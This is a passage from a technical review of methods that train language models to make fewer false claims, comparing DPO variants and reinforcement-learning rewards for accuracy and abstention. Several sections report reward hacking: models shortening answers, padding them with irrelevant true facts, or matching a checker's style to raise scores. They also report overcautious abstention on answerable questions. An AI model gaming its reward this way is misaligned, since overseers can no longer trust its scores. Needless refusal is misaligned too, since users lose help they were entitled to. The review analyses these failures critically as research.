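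The comparison somewhat favors the Wikipedia checker, because FActScore both labeled its training pairs and evaluated the result. To test for reward hacking, Tian and colleagues had people check answers from Llama 1 before and after training with that checker. These human checks confirmed that the gains are real, with accuracy rising from 58.2% to 84.6% on biographies and from 66.2% to 83.8% on medical questions. The medical gain was smaller than FActScore had measured, though, at 18 points instead of 27.

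The procedure also worked on Llama-2-Chat 7B, a finished chat model. The share of false claims in its biographies fell from 25.2% to 16.9% with the Wikipedia checker and to 18.8% with the confidence checker. The training also made the style drier. GPT-4 judged the Wikipedia-trained Llama 1 model less conversational than the SFT model in 31 of 40 cases.

### Whether accuracy carries over to other questions

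Tian and colleagues tested their biography-trained models on biographies. In *Beyond Under-Alignment*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked whether training a model to write more accurate biographies also makes it more accurate about other things. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 2,700 biography pairs each, using DPO and four related algorithms. Nearly all of the algorithms improved Llama 3's biographies. But the model barely improved on open-ended questions about other topics, and it got worse on short factual questions and questions with a false premise. The largest drop in the study was 8.47%.

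Yuan and colleagues attribute this to overly superficial training. They compared the models' token choices before and after training and found about a third as many changes on the open-ended questions as on biographies. That fits the tiny improvement on the open-ended questions. Superficial training explains the losses less well, because they didn't run the comparison on the two kinds of question where accuracy fell, and a model that has hardly changed shouldn't get worse.

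Their remedy is to add preference pairs about single claims. They ask the model repeatedly whether a claim from a biography is true, and keep the claims on which its answers differ. The correct answer becomes the preferred response and the incorrect one the rejected response. Adding about 2,000 such pairs improved results by an average of 3.45% across biographies and the other question types.

### Why ordinary training can add false claims

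Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) found in *FLAME* that training a model on more accurate answers can make it less accurate. They had Llama 2 7B write biographies from memory and also with relevant Wikipedia passages in the prompt. The passages raised its FActScore from 39.1 to 55.4. They then trained the model on both kinds of biography and tested it without the passages.

| Training of Llama 2 7B | FActScore | True / false claims per biography |
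|---|---|---|
| None (five examples in the prompt) | 39.1 | 14.4 / 22.0 |
| SFT on biographies from memory | 37.9 | 13.4 / 21.8 |
| The same, then DPO on biographies from memory, ranked by FActScore | 41.6 | 15.4 / 20.7 |
| SFT on biographies written with Wikipedia | 35.7 | 13.5 / 23.7 |
| The same, then DPO preferring biographies written with Wikipedia to those from memory | 23.5 | 12.7 / 34.9 |

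In the last row, every preferred answer came from the more accurate source, yet the model ended up with nearly three false claims for each true one. Lin and colleagues attribute this to facts in the Wikipedia-based biographies that the model doesn't know. A few thousand examples can teach it to write as if it had looked up the facts, without teaching it about people who aren't in the examples. This result is an important exception to the success of pairing a strong model's answers with a weak one's, as Olmo 3's developers did for general chat.

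The gain from ranking the model's own biographies was only 3.7 points, far below the improvement that Tian and colleagues measured for the same base model. Much of the difference probably arises because Tian and colleagues used well-known people, while Lin and colleagues included obscure ones. If the model has little accurate information about someone, all ten of its biographies will be mostly invented, and ranking them can't improve its accuracy much.

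Both stages of standard chat training can encourage false claims. In SFT, the model trains on human-written answers that may contain facts it doesn't know. In preference training, judges tend to reward longer and more detailed answers. Lin and colleagues tested both stages on Llama 2 70B. The pretrained model scored 53.1 on biographies when given examples in its prompt. SFT on 3,200 human-written answers lowered the score to 44.7, and DPO for general helpfulness lowered it further to 42.3. DPO added 3.5 true claims and 8.2 false ones per biography.

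### FLAME: treating fact-seeking prompts differently

FLAME changes both stages, but only for prompts that call for facts. The SFT model classifies each prompt by answering whether it requires factual knowledge from Wikipedia. A request for a brief history of coffee requires such knowledge, but a request for a story about a pig who goes to the moon does not. The model classified 1,013 of the 3,200 SFT prompts as fact-seeking.

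For these prompts, FLAME replaces the human answers with ones the pretrained model writes from its own knowledge, after seeing five similar prompts with human answers as examples. The other prompts keep their human answers. In the DPO stage, the model rates its own answers for helpfulness to produce 18,603 helpfulness pairs. A separate checker with access to Wikipedia supplies another 4,211 accuracy pairs for fact-seeking prompts, each made of the most and least accurate of four answers. Lin and colleagues drop an accuracy pair if its two answers differ too much in helpfulness, so that the accuracy pairs don't conflict with the helpfulness pairs.

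They measured accuracy on biographies, on the fact-seeking prompts in AlpacaEval, and on FAVA, a mixed set of knowledge questions. The last column shows how often GPT-4 preferred each model's AlpacaEval answers to those of the model trained with ordinary SFT and DPO.

| Training of Llama 2 70B | Biographies | AlpacaEval facts | FAVA | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 44.7 | 38.6 | 54.4 | 27.1% |
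| Ordinary SFT and DPO | 42.3 | 41.6 | 52.9 | 50.0% |
| Ordinary SFT, DPO on accuracy pairs only | 47.1 | 48.2 | 57.9 | 40.8% |
| FLAME SFT | 49.5 | 41.4 | 54.2 | 29.1% |
| FLAME SFT, DPO on helpfulness pairs | 46.3 | 43.9 | 55.0 | 50.4% |
| FLAME SFT, DPO on both kinds of pair | 47.9 | 48.7 | 58.9 | 51.2% |

The full FLAME method scored 5.6 to 7.1 points higher than ordinary training on all three sets, with no loss in the win rate. Training on accuracy pairs alone gave nearly the same accuracy but much less helpful answers. On biographies, most of FLAME's gain came from the new SFT data, while on the other two sets the accuracy pairs contributed more.

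The gain is modest in absolute terms. The finished model still made more false claims than true ones in its biographies (28.5 against 25.9), and its score remained below the pretrained model's 53.1. However, it wrote much longer biographies than the pretrained model, with many more true claims.

Sorting the prompts was necessary to preserve helpfulness. In a comparison using ordinary SFT, Lin and colleagues found that making accuracy pairs for every prompt raised the biography score from 45.0 to 46.8 but lowered the win rate from 51.7% to 46.8%. They also tried sorting individual sentences so that the checker would ignore phrases such as "Of course," but this lowered the biography score to 42.9, probably because the sorting was unreliable.

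The checker is a weak point. Its ranking of answers by number of errors had a correlation of only 0.34 with a ranking based on errors marked by people. Checking whole sentences instead of single claims lowered the correlation to 0.25. An automated checker can estimate a model's average accuracy well, as Min and colleagues' did, because its mistakes on individual answers partly cancel out. Making preference pairs is harder because the checker has to identify which of two answers from the same model is more accurate.

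### Mask-DPO: learning from individual sentences

Even with a perfect ranking, DPO trains the model toward some false claims and away from some true ones. In the Marie Curie example, DPO would make all of answer A more likely, including the false claim that she discovered penicillin, and all of answer B less likely, including the correct birth year.

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-DPO*, address this by leaving sentences out of the loss. Training counts only the true sentences of the preferred answer and only the false sentences of the rejected one:

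$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{true in } y_w} \log \frac{\pi(s_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_i)} \;-\; \beta \sum_{j \,\in\, \text{false in } y_l} \log \frac{\pi(s_j)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_j)}\right),$$

where each $s$ is a sentence, and its probability depends on the prompt and the sentences before it. For answer A, only the first sentence counts. The second drops out because of the penicillin claim, and the correct claim about two Nobel Prizes drops out with it. Both sentences of answer B contain an error, so training lowers the probability of each, including the true birth year in the first. Masking by sentence is therefore still fairly coarse. Min and colleagues found that 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims.

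Gu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 8,046 questions about 2,682 topics. A model called ANAH-v2 labeled each sentence as true or false, and also scored the finished model on 177 questions about new topics. To check for reward hacking, they also scored the same answers with FActScore. They used only FActScore for a further test on biographies. All scores are percentages.

| Model | New topics, ANAH-v2 | New topics, FActScore | Biographies, FActScore | True / false claims per biography |
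|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.2 | 19.4 | 30.3 | 16.8 / 31.6 |
| After Tian and colleagues' method | 56.8 | 22.7 | 38.0 | 15.9 / 24.0 |
| After DPO on ANAH-v2's labels, no mask | 68.4 | 23.4 | – | – |
| After Mask-DPO | 77.5 | 25.6 | 39.4 | 12.2 / 15.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, no extra training | 53.4 | 21.9 | 40.5 | 23.6 / 31.6 |

Gu and colleagues conclude from the FActScore results that the model did not seriously hack ANAH-v2. The model improved on both checkers, and masking did better than ordinary DPO on both. But training removed more than half of the errors as measured by ANAH-v2 (from 50.8% to 22.5%) and only about 8% of them as measured by FActScore (from 80.6% to 74.4%). ANAH-v2 scores sentences and FActScore scores claims, so the numbers shouldn't match exactly, but a gap this large suggests that part of the gain on ANAH-v2 was specific to that checker.

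The biography results have a similar limitation, because the trained 8B model halved its false claims partly by saying less. Its score nearly equals that of Llama 3.1 70B, but it makes only about half as many true claims.

This project also confirmed Lin and colleagues' warning. When the model wrote the preferred answers with a reference document in its prompt and the rejected answers without one, training lowered its ANAH-v2 score from 49.2 to 39.4. The number of sentences it wrote on the test questions rose from 937 to 2,224. It had apparently learned to write long answers, but it no longer had the document that had made them accurate. Training on pairs written by a different model, InternLM2 7B, raised the score to only 59.4, compared with 77.5 for pairs of the model's own answers.

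For a fixed amount of data, covering more topics helped more than asking more questions about each. One question on each of the 2,682 topics gave a score of 69.0, and three questions on each of 894 topics gave 65.0.

Gu and colleagues also argue that training changed the model's knowledge instead of just making its better answers more frequent. In a test similar to the Pass@K comparisons in mathematics, they sampled up to 256 answers per question and kept the one that ANAH-v2 scored highest. The trained model led the original by 22.9 points with one answer (70.7 to 47.8) and by 13.1 with 256 (94.1 to 81.0). Gu and colleagues say that the gap does not close, but it shrank by more than 40%. ANAH-v2 supplied the training labels as well as picking and scoring the answers, so the trained model would also keep a lead if it had partly learned to produce answers that ANAH-v2 scores highly.

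### Correcting existing preference data

A cheaper option is to fix preference pairs that developers already have. In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) give an example of a pair that needs fixing. When a model is asked for the capital of Australia, an annotator might prefer a fluent but wrong sentence about Sydney to the single word "Canberra". The paper's method, F-DPO, has GPT-4o-mini label each answer as factual or not, without splitting it into claims. If the preferred answer is false and the rejected one is true, F-DPO swaps them.

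It also gives more weight to pairs with one true and one false answer. For these pairs, it subtracts a constant $\lambda$ from DPO's margin:

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(m - \lambda)\big),$$

where $m$ is the true answer's log-ratio minus the false one's.

Chaduvula and colleagues used $\lambda = 100$. With $\beta = 0.1$, for example, such a pair's weight in the update starts at almost 1, instead of the usual 0.5, and stays there until $m$ nears 100. Training therefore keeps pushing the true and false answers apart long after the push from ordinary DPO would have weakened.

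The training data was 45,000 pairs based on a public preference dataset. A model had produced some of the false answers by rewriting true ones to include two or three errors. Chaduvula and colleagues trained seven open models and had GPT-4o-mini score their answers for factual accuracy from 0 to 10. The hallucination rate is the share of answers that scored below 5. The table shows this rate for four of the models with no further training, with ordinary DPO, and with F-DPO.

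| Model | Held-out prompts from the same dataset | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 42.4% → 30.2% → 8.4% | 1.7% → 2.0% → 3.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 25.8% → 29.0% → 15.4% | 2.0% → 2.9% → 2.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 7.2% → 8.0% → 0.8% | 0.9% → 1.8% → 0.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 9.8% → 14.2% → 11.6% | 4.4% → 6.2% → 4.5% |

On the held-out prompts, ordinary DPO raised the hallucination rate of five of the seven models, which supports Lin and colleagues' finding that preference training can make models less accurate. F-DPO did better than ordinary DPO on all seven. It also improved on every original model except Gemma 2 2B, although the paper describes this improvement as consistent.

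The fivefold reduction for Qwen3 8B calls for caution. GPT-4o-mini both labeled the training data and scored the results, and Chaduvula and colleagues used no second checker for this test, although GPT-4o-mini's scores correlated well with human judgments on a sample (0.8). Some of the scores also seem to measure something other than accuracy. When a user asked for a guide to breaking an agency's encryption, GPT-4o-mini gave the ordinary DPO model 1 out of 10 for factual accuracy because it complied, and gave the F-DPO model 9 for refusing. On AlpacaEval, the original models rarely scored below 5. F-DPO changed how often they did by at most two points, and Qwen3 8B got slightly worse.

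The best evidence for F-DPO comes from the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, which needs no judge. Qwen2.5 14B chose the correct answer 50.0% of the time before training, 47.2% after ordinary DPO and 58.5% after F-DPO.

### Describing pictures: RLAIF-V

Models that describe pictures often mention things that aren't there, but their descriptions can be checked against the picture. In *RLAIF-V*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) checked such descriptions claim by claim, using only open models.

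The model being trained generates several answers about a picture, using the same prompt and sampling settings so that the answers differ in content more than in style. A small Llama 3 model splits each answer into claims and turns each claim into a yes-or-no question, such as "Does the clock read around 11:20?" A labeler model then receives the picture and the question. If it gives "no" a higher probability than "yes", the claim counts as rejected.

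Yu and colleagues rank answers by the number of rejected claims, not the share. Ranking by number produced pairs that agreed better with human judgments (96.7% against 83.3% for share) and led to far fewer hallucinations after training. It also favors short answers, which have fewer chances to be wrong, so the researchers removed pairs until preferred and rejected answers had nearly the same average length. They then trained with DPO in four rounds. In each round, the latest version of the model generated new answers to about 4,000 prompts.

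In one setup, LLaVA-NeXT 34B labeled answers for the much weaker LLaVA 1.5 7B. In the other, OmniLMM 12B labeled its own answers. Object HalBench measures the share of descriptions that mention an object missing from the picture. For the human evaluation, people checked answers to 146 prompts for any hallucination. AMBER uses yes-or-no questions about pictures, and MMStar tests general ability.

| Model | Object HalBench (lower is better) | Human evaluation (lower is better) | AMBER accuracy | MMStar |
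|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 7B | 54.5% | 67.1% | 73.5% | 33.3 |
| After RLAIF-V | 10.5% | 44.5% | 76.8% | 35.4 |
| Its labeler, LLaVA-NeXT 34B | 12.6% | 53.4% | 81.4% | 51.6 |
| OmniLMM 12B | 19.4% | 52.7% | 86.5% | 39.7 |
| After RLAIF-V with its own labels | 4.5% | 35.6% | 88.0% | 40.9 |
| GPT-4V | 13.6% | 45.9% | 83.4% | 50.4 |

Hallucinations became less common in both automatic and human evaluations, but the drop was much larger in the automatic one. That evaluation, Object HalBench, counts only objects that an answer mentions but the image doesn't contain, while people also noticed other mistakes. Over a third of the best model's answers still contained a mistake.

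Yu and colleagues emphasize that OmniLMM 12B became more trustworthy than GPT-4V. It did better on four of five tests, but GPT-4V had fewer hallucinations on the fifth, MMHal-Bench, and OmniLMM's lead in the human evaluation was about 15 answers. OmniLMM was also less useful overall, winning only 28.3% of the time against GPT-4V when the comparison considered both helpfulness and accuracy.

More importantly, a labeler doesn't have to be stronger than the model it trains. OmniLMM made fewer mistakes after learning from its own labels, and LLaVA 1.5 7B ended up with fewer hallucinations than its labeler. Answering one yes-or-no question about a picture is easier than writing a whole description without an error, so a model can recognize mistakes it would make itself.

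Splitting the answers makes this possible. When LLaVA-NeXT scored whole answers, people agreed with only 66.7% of its pairs, and training on them left LLaVA 1.5's Object HalBench rate almost unchanged, at 53.1%. When it scored split answers, agreement rose to 96.7%, and training on those pairs cut the rate to 20.6% in this smaller experiment. With the weaker OmniLMM as the labeler, agreement was 90.0% and the rate fell to 33.0%. Training on an existing dataset of GPT-4V's judgments gave a rate of 37.9%, so OmniLMM did better than a stronger labeler with a harder task, although the answers in the two datasets also came from different models.

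The agreement figures are rough. Yu and colleagues counted a pair as correct if the preferred answer was at least as good as the other, so ties raised the figures. The percentages for their own labelers are all multiples of one thirtieth, so people may have checked only 30 pairs per version.

As with text, better answers from another source worked less well than the model's own. Replacing the preferred answers with human-written ones raised the hallucination rate on Object HalBench from 10.1% to 25.7%, even though the human answers were more accurate. Yu and colleagues suspect the model then learned superficial differences in style.

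RLAIF-V seems to have made the models more careful in what they wrote without making them much better at recognizing what was in an image. AMBER accuracy rose by only 3.3 points for LLaVA and 1.5 for OmniLMM, and LLaVA still scored below its labeler on that benchmark. *Context Blindness in DPO* (2026) identifies a related weakness in preference training for image models. Ordinary DPO compares two answers to the same image and doesn't teach the model how the preference should change if the image changes, so a model can learn which descriptions are usually safe without examining the image more closely.

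## Rewarding accuracy and abstention during online training

Unlike DPO on a fixed set of pairs, online training can respond to the new mistakes a model makes as it learns. But online training on mathematics and code, the most common kind so far, seems to make models state more falsehoods.

### Hallucination after reasoning training

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues at Meta, 2025) compared two open reasoning models with similar models that answer directly, using six sets of prompts that call for long factual answers. It checked the answers with VeriScore, which extracts the checkable claims and searches Google for support.

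| Model | Supported claims | True claims per answer | GPT-4o prefers it to its counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 55.0% | 30.7 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 44.7% | 27.0 | 55.0% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 51.4% | 21.9 | – |
| QwQ 32B (reasoning) | 38.3% | 27.3 | 68.0% |

QwQ made more true and more false claims than its counterpart, while DeepSeek-R1 was less accurate and gave less correct detail than its own. GPT-4o still preferred both reasoning models' answers to their counterparts', so a developer who relied on it as an evaluator would have missed these factual problems.

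Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, found the same pattern on three short-answer benchmarks. On TruthfulQA, for example, 53.0% of DeepSeek-V3's answers were truthful, against 45.2% of DeepSeek-R1's. The paper's most dramatic result is that R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 6.9% on TruthfulQA, against 36.7% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. This is weaker evidence, because R1-Distill-Qwen-7B learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's solutions and had no reinforcement learning of its own. It also scored 11.6% on a test of choosing between two answers, where guessing would get 50%, so many of its responses were probably unusable for reasons other than accuracy, such as their format.

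Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) give clearer evidence in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They tested four small open models on unanswerable problems before and after training them with PPO on about 40,000 competition problems. OpenAI's o3-mini had written some of the test problems by altering ordinary ones so that they had no answer. In one, someone erases a number from a list of consecutive integers, and the average of the rest is 35 7/17. If the list starts at 1, the erased number is 7. Without that condition, 37 also works, so the right response is "I don't know". After ordinary training, a model assumed that the list had 18 numbers and answered 37.

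Every prompt included an instruction to say "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. On unanswerable word problems labeled by people, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave that response 30% of the time before reinforcement learning and 8% after. The other three models seldom gave it before training and did so 1% of the time or less afterward.

Li and Ng explain the problem mathematically. When right answers are rare, most updates carry no signal, the model has to keep trying varied answers, and it can settle on a wrong one. That explains why a model might fail to learn the truth, but not why it stops admitting ignorance. The reward is a simpler explanation for why it stops.

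### When answering pays

Suppose a model has a probability $p$ of answering a question correctly. If a correct answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, answering is worth $p$ on average and abstaining is worth nothing. Guessing therefore always pays, however unlikely the guess is to be right. If an error costs 1, answering is worth

$$p - (1-p) = 2p - 1,$$

which is positive only when $p$ is above 50%. In general, with rewards $c$ for a correct answer, $a$ for abstaining and $w$ for a wrong answer, answering pays when

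$$p > \frac{a-w}{c-w}.$$

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026), *KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) and *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) use quite different values.

| Reward rule | Correct | Abstains | Wrong | Answering pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| TruthRL | 1 | 0 | −1 | 50% |
| KnowRL, reward for the final answer | 2 | 1 | −1 | 67% |
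| Binary retrieval-augmented reward (Chen, Asai and colleagues) | 1 | 1 | 0 | Never |

Under the last rule, abstaining always earns the maximum reward, so answering can never earn more. Only the KL penalty, which keeps the model close to its earlier behavior, encourages the model to keep answering.

The models don't calculate these probabilities, but under TruthRL's rule GRPO has much the same effect by comparing sampled answers to the same question. If one of eight answers is correct, two are abstentions and five are wrong, the average reward is −0.5. An abstention earns 0, which is above average, so it becomes more likely. GRPO reinforces abstentions whenever wrong answers outnumber correct ones. Wei and colleagues describe every group with at least one correct answer as discouraging abstention, but this example is an exception.

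Groups with no correct answer cause more trouble. With six wrong answers and two abstentions, GRPO gives each abstention an advantage of 1.73. The advantage would be the same if abstaining earned 0.5 or −0.5, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which removes the size of the gap between rewards. *KARL* (2026) reports that such groups dominate what a model learns about abstaining, and that the fixed rule of 1, 0 and −1 can push a model into abstaining on everything. All rewards are then equal and learning stops. *KARL* therefore lets the model explore what it knows before teaching it to abstain. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) argues that the KL penalty can also fail in such a collapse.

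Shi and colleagues kept the accuracy reward but replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned a reward of 1. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then refused 85% of the unanswerable word problems instead of 8%. Its GSM8K score fell from 90% to 85%. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B hardly changed until unanswerable problems made up 30% of the data.

After training only on mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 99% of unanswerable factual questions, up from 9%. Shi and colleagues take this as a sign that it had learned to recognize the limits of its knowledge. But they didn't test it on answerable factual questions, and a model that refused every factual question would score 100% on the unanswerable ones. The training also rewarded some needless refusals, since about 13% of the o3-mini problems they checked were not properly unanswerable.

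### Paying for the share of true claims

A long answer can be partly right, so Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used a continuous reward:

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\,\mathbb{1}[\text{preferred}].$$

$T$ is the number of checkable claims, and $F$ is the number of those claims that VeriScore finds support for. The last term adds $\mu$ if a judge model prefers the answer to one from the original model. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

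The 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero, but it also favors longer answers. One true claim out of one earns 0.5, while 19 out of 19 earn 0.95. Plain accuracy, as in FActScore, would give both answers a perfect score.

They trained Llama 3.1 8B on 7,000 prompts written by Llama 4, using 3,000 for SFT and 4,000 for GRPO. The original VeriScore takes about two minutes per answer, which is too slow for online training, so they ran its steps in parallel and cut the time to under five seconds. The table gives averages over the six sets of prompts.

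| Training | Supported claims | True / false claims per answer | GPT-4o prefers it to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 / 22.1 | – |
| SFT, then DPO on accuracy | 67.8% | 25.7 / – | 37.8% |
| SFT, then GRPO on accuracy only | 69.7% | 30.0 / 10.1 | 43.5% |
| The same, plus the reward for detail | 74.5% | 38.3 / 10.5 | 36.9% |
| GRPO on accuracy and the judge's preference | 68.1% | 29.0 / 10.8 | 54.4% |
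| GRPO on all three terms | 67.1% | 32.8 / 12.8 | 51.8% |

GPT-4o gave its lowest preference to the model with the most accurate and detailed answers, because that model had learned to add true statements with little bearing on the question. In an early experiment, a model with little knowledge of the immigration lawyer Leon Wildes wrote one sentence about him and then a long series of correct facts about immigration law. Adding a judge's preference to the reward largely fixed this. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues present a reward with terms for accuracy, detail and the judge's preference, but they trained their main model without the detail term.

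DPO nearly matched the main model's accuracy, but its answers were much less useful. Online training explains only part of this gap in usefulness. GRPO with a reward for accuracy alone, which has the same aim as the DPO pairs, had a win rate 5.7 points higher than DPO's, and adding the judge's preference to the reward raised it another 10.9 points. VeriScore supplied both the reward and the final measurements, though with different underlying models, and no people checked the answers.

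### Paying only for answers without contradictions

Chen, Asai and colleagues collected up to ten web pages for each prompt before training. When the model wrote an answer, a keyword search picked the eight most relevant passages, and Qwen3-32B checked the whole answer against them. The reward was 1 if it found no contradiction and 0 if it found any.

The rule therefore doesn't penalize an invented detail if no passage mentions it, but it also doesn't penalize true claims when the search is poor. It also favors shorter answers. If a model gets each claim right 95% of the time, an answer with 10 claims is free of errors about 60% of the time, and one with 30 claims only 21%.

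They trained Qwen3 8B and 4B with GRPO on WildChat prompts that GPT-4.1 had identified as calling for checkable facts. WildChat is a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models. The results below are for the 8B model. The first two columns give the percentage of false claims in long answers and the percentage of wrong answers to short questions.

| Training | False claims | Wrong answers | AlpacaEval | IFEval | GSM8K | HumanEval (code) |
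|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9 | 60.6 | 54.7 | 87.2 | 92.8 | 83.5 |
| DPO on accuracy | 53.4 | 57.2 | 53.0 | 84.5 | 90.8 | 86.7 |
| GRPO, judge's overall rating | 65.4 | 58.4 | 55.0 | 82.2 | 88.1 | 83.8 |
| GRPO, VeriScore | 40.6 | 42.3 | 42.2 | 88.7 | 92.2 | 83.4 |
| GRPO, binary reward | 37.5 | 27.6 | 53.9 | 85.2 | 93.4 | 86.1 |

The binary reward cut the share of false claims in long answers by 39.3% relative to its starting value. Performance on mathematics and code did not fall, but instruction-following declined slightly, with a loss of 2.0 points on IFEval, although the paper reports no degradation. Training on an ordinary judge's rating of overall quality made long answers less accurate, much as DPO for helpfulness did in Lin and colleagues' experiments.

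The advantage over the continuous reward is less certain. The VeriScore baseline seems to have had no term for the judge's preference, which kept answers useful in Meta's version. Chen, Asai and colleagues also stopped training whenever a general benchmark fell by more than 10%, so they chose the final model partly by its scores on those benchmarks. The VeriScore model's AlpacaEval score fell by 23%, so this rule evidently did not protect it in the same way.

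A yes-or-no reward was not enough by itself, because turning VeriScore into one, with a cutoff at 0.5, still made answers less useful. Asking the Qwen3-32B checker for a rating from 0 to 10 also made answers less useful, because the model learned to write in the style that the checker rated highly. The binary reward could be exploited too. In one test with a KL weight of 0.001, a model earned its reward by writing very short answers, and tripling the weight prevented this.

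### Separating errors from abstentions

TruthRL is for questions with short answers, which a judge model can label as correct, wrong or abstaining. Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B with GRPO on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets. Their comparison model received a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including an abstention. The table gives averages over the four sets.

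| Model | Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, with retrieved documents | None | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| | 1 or −1 | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| | TruthRL | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, from memory | None | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| | 1 or −1 | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| | TruthRL | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |

Both models almost stopped abstaining when they had no incentive to do so. Qwen's errors rose by more than its correct answers did. TruthRL cut errors by about two thirds for Llama and four fifths for Qwen. It also made Llama more accurate than it had been, because the model learned to use the retrieved documents better.

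Supervised training can also teach a model to abstain, but it generalized badly to math problems. Wei and colleagues found the CRAG questions that a model had missed in all 256 attempts and trained it to answer them with "I don't know". On GSM8K, that model abstained on 91.3% of the problems and solved 2.4%. The model trained with TruthRL solved 84.6%, slightly more than it had before training.

### Checking the reasoning

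The rewards described so far score only the final answer, but a reasoning model may write pages of claims before it. In KnowRL, GPT-4o-mini splits the reasoning into claims and checks each against reference texts. The total reward is the share of claims that are supported (0 to 1), plus a reward for the final answer and a format reward of 1 or −1. Ren and colleagues trained two 7B reasoning models this way, on questions paired with reference texts, mostly in English.

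DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was tested on 300 questions from SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. After training, its wrong answers fell from 78.0% to 57.7% and its abstentions rose from 20.3% to 40.7%. That leaves five correct answers both before and after training, so the whole improvement came from abstaining.

Ren and colleagues credit the checks on the reasoning for teaching the model the limits of its knowledge. Their own comparison of rewards points elsewhere:

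| Reward, besides format | Wrong on SimpleQA | Wrong on Chinese SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.0% | 74.3% |
| Facts in the reasoning | 80.7% | 75.3% |
| Final answer | 60.7% | 41.0% |
| Both (KnowRL) | 57.7% | 58.3% |
| Both, but −1 for abstaining | 78.7% | 84.3% |

Rewarding the model only for its reasoning increased errors. Adding the reasoning check to the reward for the final answer avoided nine errors out of 300 on SimpleQA but caused 52 more on the Chinese version. Almost all the benefit seems to come from rewarding the model for abstaining.

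The checks may be more useful when applied to individual sentences. Li and Ng's method reverses the usual update for a true sentence in a below-average answer and for a false sentence in an above-average one. In their tests, this worked better than adding the average fact score to the reward. After training on 2,000 factual questions and 8,000 mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B's share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA rose from 38.2% to 58.4%, and its score on a 500-problem sample of MATH rose from 35.7% to 75.5%. Most of the mathematics gain probably came from training on the mathematics problems.

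### Whether the models simply say less

Saying less doesn't explain these gains in truthfulness. A model can look more truthful by leaving things out, so the test for long answers is how many true claims remain after training. After training with the binary reward, Qwen3 8B's biographies shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but true claims only fell from 8.8 to 8.6, so nearly all the claims it dropped were false. Its AlpacaEval answers also became shorter without losing many comparisons. Llama 3.1 8B, trained with the continuous reward, made more true claims than before.

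For short questions, the equivalent test is how many correct answers the model gives up to avoid errors. The table shows this, calculated from the published rates. The last row is an average of five runs.

| Model and questions | Correct | Wrong | Abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, binary reward, PopQA (facts) | 20% → 18% | 71% → 27% | 8% → 55% |
| Qwen3 8B, binary reward, GPQA (science) | 49% → 44% | 50% → 28% | 1% → 28% |
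| Skywork-OR1 7B, KnowRL, Chinese SimpleQA | 7% → 3% | 58% → 28% | 35% → 68% |

On PopQA, the model avoided 44 errors for every two or three correct answers it lost. Chen, Asai and colleagues also measured needless abstention by asking the same questions without allowing "I don't know". The trained model then got 20.6% right, so abstention had withheld correct answers to only about 2.6% of the questions. On GPQA the figure was 4.6%, but some of those answers would have been lucky guesses because the test is multiple choice.

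TruthRL's models abstain on some questions they could have answered, although Wei and colleagues say they abstain only when they lack knowledge. With retrieved documents, the model trained for accuracy alone was 7.8 percentage points more accurate than the TruthRL model trained from the same starting point. Some of its additional correct answers were guesses, but the gap is too large for guessing to explain all of it.

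KnowRL does worst on this test. Skywork lost more than half of its correct answers, and F1, a score that combines accuracy with the share of questions answered, fell for both models on both sets in the five-run evaluation. Ren and colleagues report that reasoning did not decline, with GPQA and AIME scores slightly higher than before. Abstaining on most questions is still reasonable for a model that can answer only 7% of them correctly.

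### Setting the balance

How often a model should abstain depends on how much an error costs. Wei and colleagues trained Llama on CRAG with three rewards for abstaining:

| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Correct | Wrong | Abstains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

They call 0 the best choice because it gives the highest truthfulness score, which is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones. Under this score, an error does as much harm as a correct answer does good. If an error did three times as much harm, as it might in medicine, a reward of 0.5 would be better.

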